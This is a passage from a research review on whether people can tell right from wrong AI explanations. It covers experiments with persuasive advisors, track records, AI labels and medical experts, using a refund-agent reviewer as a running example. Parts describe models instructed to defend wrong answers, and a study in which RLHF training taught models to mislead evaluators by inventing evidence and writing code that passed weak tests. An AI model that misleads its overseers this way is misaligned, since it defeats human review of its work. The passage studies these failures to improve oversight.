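Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four discussions, the advisor built up a record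 of being always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every discussion, while the 128 students in Experiment 2 did not. The fifth question in both experiments was one the student had been very unsure about.

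Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also compared conversations with a message that stated an answer without giving reasons. This time, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer.

In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online received feedback and advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. As in the first two experiments, the advisor was right about half the time on the fifth question. The table shows how many people adopted the advisor's answer to that question after a conversation.

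| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Average starting confidence | Advisor always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
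| 4, another person | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

People who got feedback relied much more on a model that had been right, but the model's record made no clear difference when there was no feedback. The 48% for the always-wrong model in Experiment 3 is higher than the 38% for the always-right one, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

The 67% is less encouraging than it looks, because these people had seen the model be right only four times. Its argument then persuaded them to give up a correct answer they had held with about 95% confidence. They learned from feedback whom to trust, but it didn't help them see that this argument was wrong. In Experiment 3, the average of the two rates is 44% with feedback and 43% without. Feedback moved false acceptances from the advisor with the bad record to the one with the good record, and left the total about the same.

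Feedback also didn't make people cautious enough when they were unsure of their own answer. In Experiment 1, 61% followed a model that they knew had been wrong four times running, whereas about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The students who had this model rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, so they relied on it more than their ratings suggested. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, students suspected that the always-wrong model made more errors than the always-right one, yet followed the two equally often.

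#### Reasons, true and false

In Experiment 3, the model's arguments more than doubled false acceptance. After a conversation, 42% of students gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% after a bare message. In the first four discussions without feedback, students who disagreed with the model adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, compared with 25% and 32% with bare messages. The arguments therefore made students more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong, but also better at telling the two apart.

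The improvement depended on how confident people were in their original answers. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. This is a problem for reviewers without access to the records, who often have no firm belief of their own to set against the machine's. Even among answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

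People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who claimed more expertise in the subject were not. Models that flattered the participant succeeded more often, even when the researchers looked only at the model's opening message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't tell whether it caused the difference.

GPT-4.5, which the researchers used in the first three experiments, occasionally stopped defending the answer it had been told to defend when pressed. The answer was false in almost all of these cases. GPT-5 never did this in 702 conversations, so a model's persistence is not a reliable sign that its answer is right.

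#### Models compared with people

In Experiment 4, people ended up agreeing with the language model in 83% of all discussions and with the human advisor in 65%. The model already had an advantage in the first discussion, before either had a record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors, which fits the fall in agreement to 55% for the model that had been right half the time. Human advisors' records had little effect on how often people agreed with them.

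This difference may help reconcile algorithm appreciation with algorithm aversion. Some researchers explain aversion by saying that people expect computers to be perfect, so they judge a computer's visible errors more harshly than a person's. If so, people would keep their high initial trust in a machine whose errors they never saw.

The difference between 83% and 65% may not be due to the source alone, because the messages differed too. The human advisors were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they didn't believe, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. A human expert might have done much better. On the fifth question, people accepted 78% of the model's true answers and 63% of its false ones, compared with 65% and 33% for the human advisors. The gap between true and false answers was larger for the human advisors, but not by a statistically significant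 amount.

Participants were also poor at telling incompetence from dishonesty. After four wrong answers and feedback on each, students in Experiment 1 rated it about equally likely that the model had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9), though only the second was true. A reviewer who mistakes deliberate deception for honest error might give the agent better data, which would not solve the problem.

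The participants in these experiments had no money at stake, and each had only five short conversations. The model had also been told to persuade, whereas a deployed agent may admit uncertainty. The rates are probably better evidence of how little people learn from an assistant's record without feedback than of how often they follow an ordinary assistant.

### What an AI label can do

One proposed safeguard is to label machine-written text so that readers can discount it. The experiments with AI specialists in effect tested such a label, because auditors saw the same evidence with only the description of its source changed. The label greatly reduced auditors' reliance on the evidence in some conditions and made little difference in others, such as when the memo was more specific. The discounted evidence was the audit firm's reason to correct a client's figure, so the label probably made some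 judgments worse.

Jones and colleagues did not tell participants in Experiment 4 whether their advisor was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. They still followed it more than others followed a human advisor. About half of those with a human advisor also believed they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they were persuaded (51% against 47%). People's guesses are weaker evidence than a randomly assigned label, since something in the conversation may have influenced both the guess and the answer. Still, these results give little reason to expect that knowing the source is an AI will protect a reader from a persuasive argument.

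A label also can't do much by itself to help reviewers tell right explanations from wrong ones, because it is the same on both. The shop's reviewer already knows that the refund agent is a machine. Knowing how often this agent has been wrong about refunds would be more useful.

### What a track record is worth when outcomes stay hidden

Suppose the reviewer accepted all 12 explanations the agent gave over a year and never learned that any of them was wrong. How much this record should reassure the reviewer depends on whether they would have found out about a wrong explanation.

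A reviewer might think an agent equally likely to be reliable, with 5% of its explanations wrong, or unreliable, with 40% wrong. If the reviewer checked all 12 explanations and found them right, the chance that the agent is reliable would rise from 50% to more than 99%. If only one wrong explanation in 20 comes to light, 12 months without a complaint would raise that chance only to about 55%. If none does, it would stay at 50%, however long the record grew. Fully checking three of the 12, chosen at random, and finding them all right would raise it to about 80%. A few checked explanations are therefore much better evidence of reliability than a long record of accepted ones.

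The reviewer needs to know how often the agent gives a convincing innocent explanation when there is a fault, but even a checked record may include few months with faults. If faults cause one overshoot in ten, only about one of 12 checked explanations will come from a faulty month. The agent could have earned nearly all of its good record in months when the innocent explanation was true.

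## Laboratory experiments with machine-written explanations

Experimenters can ensure they have enough faulty cases by choosing how many wrong answers people see. In the study by Palod and colleagues, each participant judged four right and four wrong DeepSeek R1 answers to exam problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification of the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

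### From precision and recall to false acceptance

Palod and colleagues report recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision, the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half the answers were wrong, these two figures together determine the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

The group that saw justifications had a recall of 75.0% and a precision of 56.2%. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people like them would accept 75 of the right ones. Those 75 would make up 56.2% of everything they accepted, so they would accept about 133 answers in all (75 ÷ 0.562). The remaining 58 would be wrong, which is a false-acceptance rate of 58%. As a formula:

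> share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The same calculation for each group gives these results, rounded to whole numbers:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Justification | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
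| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The paper also reports figures from a direct count of the accepted wrong answers, and these differ from the derived figures by just over a point at most.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are persuasive but not informative, and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers don't quite support this. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was wider with every kind of text than with none, and it was as wide with traces as with arguments on both sides. Compared with people who read no explanation, those who read traces accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while those who read both sides accepted slightly more right answers and fewer wrong ones. An organization that loses far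 more from a missed fault than from a needless investigation should prefer the second pattern.

Traces may have helped because some were visibly poor. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 36% when they said it had not. Their judgments were accurate 67% of the time when they called the trace unhelpful, compared with 56% when they called it helpful. But they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

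### Why "false trust" was highest with no explanation

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the other groups. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but their table shows a decrease.

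False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers with no explanation, people would accept 61 of the right ones and 53 of the wrong ones, for a false trust of 47%. With a justification, they would accept 75 and 58. That is 14 more right answers and five more wrong ones, so false trust would drop to 44%. Guessing would give a false trust of 50% when half the answers are wrong. People who saw only the answer came close to that, and Palod and colleagues suggest they knew too little to judge an answer on its own.

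A reviewer can use false trust to estimate how likely an accepted explanation is to be wrong, but only where wrong explanations are as common as they were in the experiment. The false-acceptance rate doesn't depend directly on how common wrong explanations are, so it is more useful for comparing procedures.

### What 25 people per group can show

Each group judged at most 100 wrong answers, since 25 people saw four each. With so few judgments, a drop like the one from 53% with no explanation to 47% with arguments on both sides would occur by chance about one time in three. A difference like the one between justifications (58%) and arguments on both sides (47%) would occur by chance about one time in eight. Both estimates treat every judgment as independent, but one trusting participant could accept all four wrong answers, so the true uncertainty is greater.

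The rise in accepted right answers has better support. With traces or justifications, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to about 75%. By the same rough calculation, an increase like that would occur by chance only about one time in 30. The study gives fair evidence that these texts make people accept more right answers, but only a hint that arguments on both sides make them accept fewer wrong ones.

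### When arguments on both sides help

Palod and colleagues asked a model to explain in up to 250 words why the answer might be correct, and in up to 250 words why it might be incorrect. Unlike in a debate between models, neither side could reply to the other. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument for its answer works through the calculation, while the argument against only lists slips that someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong and arriving at option B. A reader might notice that none of these is an actual mistake in R1's solution. When the answer is wrong, the argument against it may include the real error.

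A useful argument against the explanation for the refunds would be "400 new buyers could not have returned $40,000 of goods." Arguing only that "the sales data may contain errors" is less useful because that objection applies equally to every month.

Another experiment suggests that arguments on both sides can make judgment worse when people could have judged well without help. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions about everyday life, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading GPT-4o's arguments for it, against it, or both. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with 1,000 that other people had given earlier without reading any arguments. The table averages the results over the two sets of questions.

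| Shown with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Arguments on both sides lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.70 but left those of wrong answers almost unchanged. Even arguments in favor of a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a text argues that something obvious is plausible, readers take this as a hint that it is only plausible.

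The model could generate objections to almost anything, including correct answers. The correct answer to the radio question was the bedroom, and the model generated the objection that many people share a bedroom. A reviewer who already has good reason to believe an explanation may learn nothing from such an objection and still become less sure, much as Chung's accountants became less sure when they argued against their own accurate judgments.

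The two experiments may be compatible, because Palta and colleagues asked about common sense and Palod and colleagues asked about problems that most participants could not solve. Palod and colleagues also asked people beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When people said they knew the answer, they judged 80.0% of R1's answers correctly with no explanation but only 61.5% with arguments on both sides. When they thought they could solve the problem with more time, the order reversed, and they judged 47.4% correctly with no explanation and 64.0% with both sides. When they said they could not solve it, they judged 46.7% correctly with no explanation, 56.7% with both sides and 58.9% with the full trace. These subgroups are even smaller than the main groups, so the reversal needs a larger test.

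The shop's reviewer cannot see the orders and probably has no firm opinion about the campaign. This is closer to the situation in which seeing both sides seemed to help.

### Neutral writing persuades as well as salesmanship

People could also have trouble because a model's explanations oversell its answers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They showed 320 people facts about a student or a working adult, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student had passed a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. A quarter of the participants got no explanation of the prediction. The others read one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

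The researchers had predicted that stronger persuasion would increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups. Only neutral explanations clearly increased reliance compared with showing the prediction alone. The increase for persuasive explanations was marginal, and reliance tapered off for the extreme ones, perhaps because the overt persuasion put people off. People also took longer to judge the extreme explanations.

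In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions about as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. Equal increases should have raised accuracy a little. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so if people had followed it 5 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, they would have gained 3.5 points of accuracy from its right predictions and lost 1.5 from its wrong ones. Either reliance increased mainly on the wrong predictions, or the gain in accuracy was too small to detect.

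Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested which styles of writing best sustain trust in a wrong answer. They gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law. The AI's answer was right for 10 of the questions and wrong for 30. Another model, Llama 3.3, wrote an explanation for each answer, and the researchers varied four features of its writing:

- **reasoning**, such as working step by step, giving an analogy or admitting uncertainty
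- **evidence**, which could be citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or neither
- **tone**, which was neutral, flattering or sympathetic
- **format**, which was plain text or text with visual emphasis.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations persuade best when they resemble expert communication. Their ranking of particular combinations is less reliable, because the four features allow 126 combinations and each received about 65 ratings on average. Equations and proofs appear in all ten of the least persuasive combinations but also in five of the ten most persuasive.

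Both experiments suggest that false explanations may not sound pushy. The refund agent could write, "A 2025 retail survey found that first-time buyers return 31% more goods than regular customers." This claim sounds calm and specific even though it may be invented, but the reviewer can at least look for the survey. Fan and colleagues propose using software to check every number and citation and mark any it cannot confirm, but they did not test this.

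### Logic, knowledge and difficulty

A reader who cannot check the facts in an explanation can still check whether the conclusion follows from them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how much this check helps. They had 589 people rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants read an AI's verdict on the headline, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation for it written by GPT-3.

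A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Explanations of wrong verdicts also changed people's ratings more than explanations of correct verdicts did. The researchers had not originally planned this comparison, and people already close to the truth may have had less room to move towards it.

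Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation by whether its reasons, if true, would prove the verdict. When the AI called a false headline true, bad logic lowered belief in the headline by 0.35 points compared with good logic, about as much as an explanation had added on average. When the AI called a true headline false, bad logic made no significant difference.

In this experiment, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about the subject believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. They rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so a confident explanation may have made them feel informed. Scores on a test of how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind did not predict who would be misled.

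Fan and colleagues found knowledge more useful. When participants said they had based their trust on what they already knew, their average trust rating was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. When they said they had based it on the explanation, as they did about 65% of the time, the averages were 4.59 and 4.53. This small difference suggests that people who rely on the explanation can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. But participants chose which reason to give, and someone who recognizes an error is likely to credit their own knowledge. Over all the questions, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones.

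Knowing the particular answer seems to help, while feeling well informed about the subject does not, much as Jones and colleagues found in conversations.

Trust in wrong answers also depended on the question. On easy questions, people rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right answers at 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in health and business, but much less in mathematics, history and law. An explanation of refunds probably belongs with the business questions, where people can mistake a plausible figure for proof.

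#### Who was most affected

Fan and colleagues identify younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI as the most vulnerable. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers 0.14 points less than right ones, while those over 65, a small group, trusted them 1.07 points less. The difference was 0.19 points among people without a degree and between 0.5 and 0.6 among those with one.

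People who already trusted AI gave wrong answers more trust than other participants did. But they trusted right answers much more than wrong ones (5.78 against 4.61), and this gap of 1.17 points was the widest among the groups compared by initial trust in AI. An organization that chose reviewers only for their distrust of AI might therefore reject more right answers without getting better at telling them from wrong ones.

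#### Right answers with wrong reasons

An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the answer it supports is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. An AI gave some of them correct advice with incorrect explanations. These people performed worse both with the AI's help and afterwards, when they classified buildings alone, because they had learned the wrong features to look for.

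This could happen to the shop even in a month when the agent pays every refund correctly. Suppose refunds rose because of a faulty batch of kettles, but the agent blames the campaign. The reviewer is right to conclude that the agent paid the refunds correctly, but will expect another rise after the next campaign. If the agent then starts paying claims twice, the reviewer will already have an innocent explanation for the increase.

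### Training a model on people's approval

In most of these experiments, researchers chose which wrong answers people would see or told a model to defend them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training could produce misleading explanations without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to score well with the second. This training could reward wrong answers that seem right as well as correct ones.

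The researchers compared models before and after such training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading the model's argument for one of them. They had the passage but little time to search it. In the other, 10 students had 10 minutes to decide whether a computer program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

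| Task and source of the score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a scorer trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a scorer trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, scored by the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved the models' outputs more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. On the programming task, their code was harder to read, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent about as long on these outputs as on those from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

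*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gave the first evidence from real evaluators that training a model on approval can lead people to accept wrong answers more often, but later work disputes how far this applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant part of the findings. During training, the code cut the passages so short that the model usually could not have found the answer. It also left the passage out of the scorer's input, so the scorer could reward an argument only for sounding right.

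Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full passages, a newer model and a reasoning step. Accuracy rose along with the score. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two setups. They accept that training a model on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead those people. The original team replied that many developers shorten texts this way, and that hiding the passage from the scorer imitated supervisors who have no time to read it.

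The evaluators made real errors, whatever caused the models to write as they did. But nobody has proven that a well-built training process would have the same effect. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on whether its answers were correct misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

The disputed setup also resembles the shop's position. If the shop trained its agent on the approval of a reviewer who never sees the orders, that reviewer would be in the same position as the scorer that never saw the passage.

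### From exam answers to unexplained refunds

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. A wrong judgment cost Palod's participants 25 cents, while the shop could lose $10,000. Higher stakes might make people read more carefully, but that may not be enough to catch wrong answers. Wen's evaluators on the reading task earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, used their full three minutes, and still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers.

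Most participants were also members of the public judging material outside their work. A bookkeeper who has seen many sales campaigns might know that they rarely raise refunds by 40%. Fan and colleagues caution that professionals may start with different levels of trust and respond differently to particular styles. The explanations came from models that are old by late 2026, and wrong explanations from current models may be harder to catch. However, Marusich and colleagues generated new explanations with more recent models and found them similar enough to expect much the same results.

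Explaining an exam answer also differs from explaining an anomaly. R1's answer to an integral was either right or wrong, and its explanation supported that answer. With the refunds, the reviewer must judge the agent's explanation itself, which can be right about $5,000 and wrong about the other $35,000. Participants in these experiments were not asked whether a stated cause was large enough to explain the full effect. The AI was also solving someone else's problem rather than explaining its own actions, so participants had less reason to wonder what it might be leaving out.

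Finally, the experimenters chose how often the AI was wrong, which was half the time in Palod's experiment and three-quarters of the time in Fan's. In the shop, a fault causes only one in ten overshoots. If the reviewer accepted right and wrong explanations at the same rates as Palod's participants, about 8% of the explanations accepted after reading a justification would hide a fault. That would be about 9% without a justification and 7% with arguments on both sides. All three are above the 5% at which the shop should investigate. A reviewer who expects few faults might also accept more explanations, both right and wrong, than participants who often saw wrong answers, but these experiments did not measure how many more.

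## Experiments with doctors and expert evaluators

A bookkeeper who knows how little a typical sales campaign adds to refunds has expertise that most laboratory participants lack. Three large experiments tested how well such expertise protects people from a machine's wrong answers, and their results partly conflict. Wrong answers seemed to do primary care physicians no harm, and radiologists did best with long explanations. But when evaluators screened proposals for a prize, written reasons swayed experts about as much as students.

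### What explanations did for lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only the model's classification and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to people's unaided accuracy.

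| Shown with the photograph | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Verdict and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Verdict and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Verdict and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which covers the version *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, gives about the same gain and loss for written explanations.

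With only two possible answers, anyone who got an image wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with the AI. The last row therefore means that people accepted 13.4 points more of the right verdicts and 21.1 points more of the wrong ones. They became more lenient and slightly worse at telling the two apart. Their accuracy still rose because five out of six verdicts were right. The increase may be smaller for right verdicts partly because people who already agreed with one could not switch to it.

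After adjusting for people's backgrounds, Xu and colleagues estimated that written explanations did 4.8 points more harm than the verdict alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The estimate is uncertain because each person saw only two wrong verdicts.

If people always responded as they did here, a written explanation would produce more correct decisions than a bare verdict unless the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. Suppose the shop's reviewer responded like these lay people to 100 explanations, ten of which hid a fault. With written explanations instead of bare verdicts, the reviewer would avoid about four needless investigations, saving roughly $2,200, but would miss an extra 0.65 faults on average, costing $6,500. The shop would lose about $4,300 overall, even though the reviewer made more correct decisions.

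#### Why vague explanations appeal

Three dermatologists graded the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay people trusted the written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and this preference was more noticeable when the explanations were poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

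GPT-4V rarely invented a feature. More often, it cited a medical criterion that the image met only partly or unclearly. In one case, it wrongly diagnosed an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma and explained that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person can see that the mole is uneven but doesn't know how uneven a harmless one can be.

The refund agent's statement that first-time buyers return more goods could persuade the reviewer in the same way. It may be true of most shops, and the reviewer can see nothing that contradicts it, but it doesn't include how many more goods first-time buyers returned this month.

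### How well the physicians resisted

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had six years of practice on average. The physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 9.5 of every 12 cases.

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with a prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but a difference of that size would occur by chance more than one time in four.

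When the AI was wrong, no kind of explanation measurably lowered the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that training and experience protected them. This may be partly true, but the physicians were right so rarely that their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who switches from a wrong diagnosis of eczema to the AI's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease has accepted a false answer without becoming less accurate. To measure resistance directly, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

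The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence, because the students did the same task as the physicians. The students relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and it was lower among people with more expertise in skin disease.

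But ignorance can look like deference on this measure. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of missing every diagnosis in the two or three cases where the AI was wrong, and would then look deferential. So the physicians may have seemed less deferential partly because they knew more of the answers. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's verdict (65.8% against 72.5%). The people who most need help are plausibly the easiest to mislead, but some would have missed those images anyway.

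Written explanations did seem to help the physicians judge their own reliability. Their confidence correlated more closely with their accuracy when they had these explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08), and this benefit remained when the AI was wrong. If the result holds up, an organization could use an expert's doubts to decide which cases to investigate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations made dermatologists more confident and more trusting than conventional AI did. A general rise in confidence would be less useful, however, because reviewers would investigate less without knowing more.

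### When the AI answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half the participants judged each image alone, then saw the output and could revise their answer. The other half saw the output from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

Final accuracy did not differ measurably between the two orders for lay people or physicians, but the kind of error may have changed. The paper reports worse outcomes for both groups when a wrong AI answer came first. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, though not statistically significant after adjustment.

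Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that received written explanations. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in the protection expertise gives. The evidence is thin. Dividing 153 physicians among eight conditions leaves about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four people. The measure also has the flaw described above.

Earlier research on diagnostic software seems to favor the opposite order. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite evidence that suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. The two findings are compatible if an early suggestion has more influence. That influence helps when most suggestions are right and missed problems are about as harmful as false alarms. It is a poor choice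 for a shop that loses 20 times as much from a missed fault as from a needless investigation, so the shop has reason to test procedures that make the reviewer commit to a view before seeing the suggestion.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Spitzer and colleagues studied 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, errors included:

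- a short answer giving one diagnosis and little or no reasoning
- a list of five possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely, with a brief reason for each
- one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

The radiologists made 2,020 assessments. Spitzer and colleagues reported how often the radiologists agreed with GPT-4 separately for right and wrong explanations, so most of the agreement rates below are ranges. For the list, the rates are for agreement with its first diagnosis.

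| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Agreed with right diagnoses | Agreed with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step explanations clearly improved accuracy compared with no AI. They also beat the short answers by 7.2 points and the lists by 9.7.

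Spitzer and colleagues say the gain came from radiologists being better able to spot GPT-4's errors when they could follow its reasoning. The table supports this for the comparison with lists but not with short answers. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they read a short answer or a step-by-step explanation. The explanations did better than short answers because radiologists accepted more of the right diagnoses and because GPT-4 gave more right diagnoses when asked to explain itself.

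This second reason could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points. GPT-4 was right in 5 more cases out of 100 with step-by-step explanations than with short answers, and radiologists accepted about nine in ten right diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two. But when they kept only cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% with no AI. The second check is fairer but excludes many cases in which the format could have mattered, so it remains uncertain whether the explanation itself helped or asking for one produced better diagnoses.

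It is more striking that radiologists often accepted wrong diagnoses from the lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five possibilities made the list seem complete to them. This is similar to how auditors stopped searching after thinking of one or two causes, and it supports Ballou's decision to leave specific causes off his page of reminders. However, GPT-4 made errors in seven cases with the lists, five with the short answers and four with the step-by-step explanations. These were not all the same cases, which could explain some of the difference in acceptance.

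#### What the radiologists were checking

The radiologists seem to have paid more attention to the diagnosis than to the reasons for it. With step-by-step explanations, they agreed with correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the explanation was also correct and 94.0% of the time when it was wrong. They could judge the scan themselves, so a wrong explanation for a correct diagnosis did little harm.

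In the example of a "step-by-step" explanation that the paper prints, GPT-4 names the diagnosis first and then lists the findings that support it, so the text is closer to an after-the-fact justification than to a reasoning trace. The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a few reasons. The experiment therefore compared longer arguments with shorter ones more than it compared answers with and without an argument.

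### Screening proposals for a prize

The third experiment took place within a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social entrepreneurs and screens thousands of applications each year before outside judges see them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 proposals from its 2024 challenge on health equity, making 3,002 decisions in total. They counted 72 of the screeners as experts, mostly staff and reviewers connected with MIT Solve. The other 156 were students.

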